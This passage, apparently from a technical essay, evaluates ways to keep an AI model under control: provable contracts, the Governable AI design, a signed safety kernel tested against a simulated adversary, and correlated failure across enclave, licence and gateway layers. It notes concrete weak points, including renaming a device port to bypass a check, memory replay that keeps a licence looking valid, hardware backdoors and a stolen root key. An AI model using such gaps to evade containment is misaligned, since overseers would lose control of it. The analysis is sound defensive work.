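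The inspector can make a similar comparison between the licences issued and the hall's power consumption. But eight hidden accelerators drawing 700 watts each would add only 0.8 percent to the consumption of 1,000 others, which a meter could easily miss. The value of a search that finds nothing depends on who carried it out, so the inspector should hire outsiders. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that they have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack their kernel.

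### Proof before action

Testing can find a way around a rule but can't show that there is none. A mathematical proof might, and the provable contracts that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 are the most ambitious attempt to use one. Omohundro explains in a later essay, *Regulating AGI*, how a contract would act as a gatekeeper:

1. People write the rule in a formal language.
2. The AI system proposes an action and supplies a proof that the action obeys the rule.
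3. A small program on secure hardware or a blockchain checks the proof.
4. The action goes ahead only if the proof is valid.

Nobody has to trust the AI system, because a false proof fails the check. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, and Omohundro cites a checker with only 708 lines of code. A "meta-contract" could restrict changes to the rule, for instance by requiring a vote. AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, so the harder tasks now are to write the rule and to secure the hardware that applies it.

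Tegmark and Omohundro argue that anything less than proof is unsafe. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate it, and a capable adversary may find that sequence. The argument is sound for a system described completely in mathematics, but it doesn't cover anything the description leaves out.

They did not build a provable contract or prove anything about a particular device. They list several problems as unsolved, including developing a practical mathematical theory of secure hardware, detecting every physically possible kind of tampering, and building sensors with reliable readings. Omohundro accepts that the proof-checking hardware must itself be secure, and that someone with physical access can probe or alter it. In the example, proving that an address is on the permitted list would be trivial, but the inspector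 would still need to know whether the device read the right address from the right cable.

### Governable AI

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) claim a security proof that holds even against an AI of "infinite intelligence" that knows every flaw in the system. Their design puts a computer between the AI and the equipment it controls, such as a car's brakes. A program on this computer checks each command against a set of rules and replaces forbidden commands with safe ones. Before the program starts, a security chip checks its signature.

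The proof has five steps:

1. The security chip loads the checking program only if its signature is valid, so the program is the approved one.
2. The program loads rules only if their signature is valid, so they are the approved rules.
3. The program applies the rules exactly.
4. The rules let through only acceptable commands.
5. Every command that reaches the equipment is therefore acceptable.

Steps 3 and 4 are assumptions, so the proof shows only that the computer loaded the approved files. Wang and colleagues also assume that nobody attacks the hardware physically and that the AI runs on a separate machine from the equipment. They simplify the cryptography too. For example, they assume that checking a signature reproduces the signed data, which isn't true of two of the signature methods they recommend. That part of the proof is probably fixable. The proof also doesn't model versions,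 so it doesn't cover an old rulebook with a valid signature, although the design does check version numbers.

A more serious problem is that a signed program can still have flaws, since the signature only shows who approved it. The prototype relies on Linux to keep other programs away from the port that controls the equipment. An adversary that knows every flaw in Linux could presumably get past this protection. The paper's sample code recognises the port by its file name, so a program with administrator rights could probably avoid the check by giving the same port a second name.

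Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, plan routes on grids of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 squares. It succeeded in 90, 70 and 10 percent of trials by itself, and in all of them when the checking program rejected illegal moves and let it try again. This shows that the program can correct a model's mistakes, but the model wasn't trying to escape, which would be a much harder test. In separate tests, Linux blocked an altered program and altered rules from loading, and stopped an unauthorised program from opening the port.

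### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel, of the company ARYA Labs, built a kernel that runs as its own process. Every action it allows leaves a signed entry in a log that outsiders can check. They give two proofs about its fail-closed behaviour. For the first, they used a logic program called Z3 to show that, in an abstract model of the system, an action gets through only if the kernel allowed it and communication did not fail. For the second, they used a tool called Kani to check part of the actual code for every possible input.

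The proven part is a function that decides whether requests may go ahead after the kernel has been unreachable. It has three possible states and two yes-or-no inputs, which makes 12 cases, and an ordinary test also covers them all. The proof is complete, but only for a very small piece of the system. Other code supplies the two inputs, using a clock among other things. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the code that signs permissions, keeps the log and evaluates policies, but did not prove it correct.

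They also ran an adversary against a copy of the company's self-modifying AI system. The adversary attempted 1,000 changes, and the kernel refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts. After the researchers activated the kill switch, the kernel refused another 300 changes, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate campaign of 6,240 authorisation requests, no forged or replayed permission got through.

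The researchers chose the types of attack, so the 704 attempts were not a random sample of all possible attacks. If they had been, the true success rate would probably be below 0.5 percent. The actual rate could be higher, because an adversary that finds one trick that works can repeat it. Dobrin and Chmiel treat the result as evidence about the attacks they tried, not as proof that no other attack would work. They also assumed, without testing it, that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key.

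One of their findings is a good reason to repeat the acceptance checks after every update. When they rewrote the kernel in another programming language, the old and new versions matched in all 1,000 comparison tests. But the first full daily comparison on the live system found nine differences that an earlier, partial check had missed.

### A proof about a model of the hardware

A proof about a computer relies on assumptions about it, for example that memory always returns the last value written. Real memory can behave differently. Omohundro mentions Rowhammer, an attack that changes stored bits by accessing nearby memory cells in certain patterns. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A valid proof about the chip's logic would miss this attack, because the capacitor is not part of the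 logic.

Supporters of formal proof have answered this objection. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework in which a proof shows that an AI system meets a safety requirement within a mathematical model of its surroundings. A later defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, quotes a critic's example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had verified its software, but their guarantee did not cover a short circuit or a defective transistor.

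*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a useful model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. If the model allows everything the real machine might do, and more, then anything true of all the model's behaviour is also true of the machine's. The paper also recommends monitoring the system and switching to a simpler backup when the measurements contradict the model. Another suggestion is to approve the system for a limited time, much like a licence, and shut it down unless it passes verification again.

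If the operator can attach a device to the memory, a cautious formal model must allow any read to return an older value. Nobody can then prove that the enclave stops the AI model when the licence expires, because the program might keep reading "licence valid" forever. The failed proof shows that the designers need either memory that guarantees freshness or a usage allowance that never leaves the chip.

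Monitoring helps less here, because an attacker can choose a change that the monitor doesn't measure. The defence is therefore convincing against heat, wear and random faults, but only partly so against an attacker who looks for anything missing from the model.

Formal proof is most useful for the small program at the centre of the rule. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs about the effects of DNA are far beyond today's science, but he broadly supported using AI to produce verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Proving that a program correctly compares an address with a list is well within reach. The inspector could reasonably require that proof and rely on tests for everything around the program.

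### How often three layers fail together

The figures in this calculation are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose three layers protect the example, and each could contain the model by itself:

- an enclave that erases the key to the weights
- a licence check that halts the accelerators
- a gateway that blocks forbidden connections

Each of the three fails in one attack out of ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

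But suppose the authoriser relies on attestations from the same processor maker for all three. Anyone who has the maker's root key, which underlies all its certificates, can make a false program look genuine in every layer. If the chance of this is 5 percent, the probability that all three layers fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1 percent. That is 51 times as high as the figure for independent layers.

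| Single change | Calculation | All layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ | 5.1 percent |
| Add a fourth layer that relies on the same root key | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1⁴ | 5.01 percent |
| Halve each layer's own failure rate | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05³ | 5.01 percent |
| Halve the chance that someone has the root key | 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.1³ | 2.6 percent |
| Make one layer independent of the root key | 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1³ | 0.6 percent |

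Making one layer independent helps most by far. For instance, the landlord could control a switch that cuts power to the accelerators when the licences stop. A thief with the processor maker's key couldn't turn the power back on. This switch could replace the licence check as one of the three layers, even if it also failed one time in ten.

The acceptance tests can't measure the 5 percent, because a stolen key changes nothing until the thief uses it. So the inspector has to look for shared causes in the list of trusted things. Anything that appears under all three layers deserves more attention than a weakness in only one.

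### The verdict on the example

If the system passes every software-only test but the laboratory extracts the key to the weights with a device attached to the memory, the inspector can still accept the system as protection against an AI that has only software access. This requires that the servers have current firmware, live migration is off, the agent's tools run on a separate server, and one layer does not depend on the processor maker.

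Because of the laboratory's result, the inspector should not accept the system as secure against the operator. That could change if the landlord bought and guarded the servers, but the landlord would then need the same scrutiny as the key holders. The inspector also can't accept the system as secure against the processor maker, because the maker could sign false attestations.

The certificate of acceptance should name the adversary and the firmware and software versions that the inspector tested. It should expire, perhaps after 90 days or at the next update, whichever comes first. The authoriser can enforce this by refusing to renew licences once the certificate has expired.
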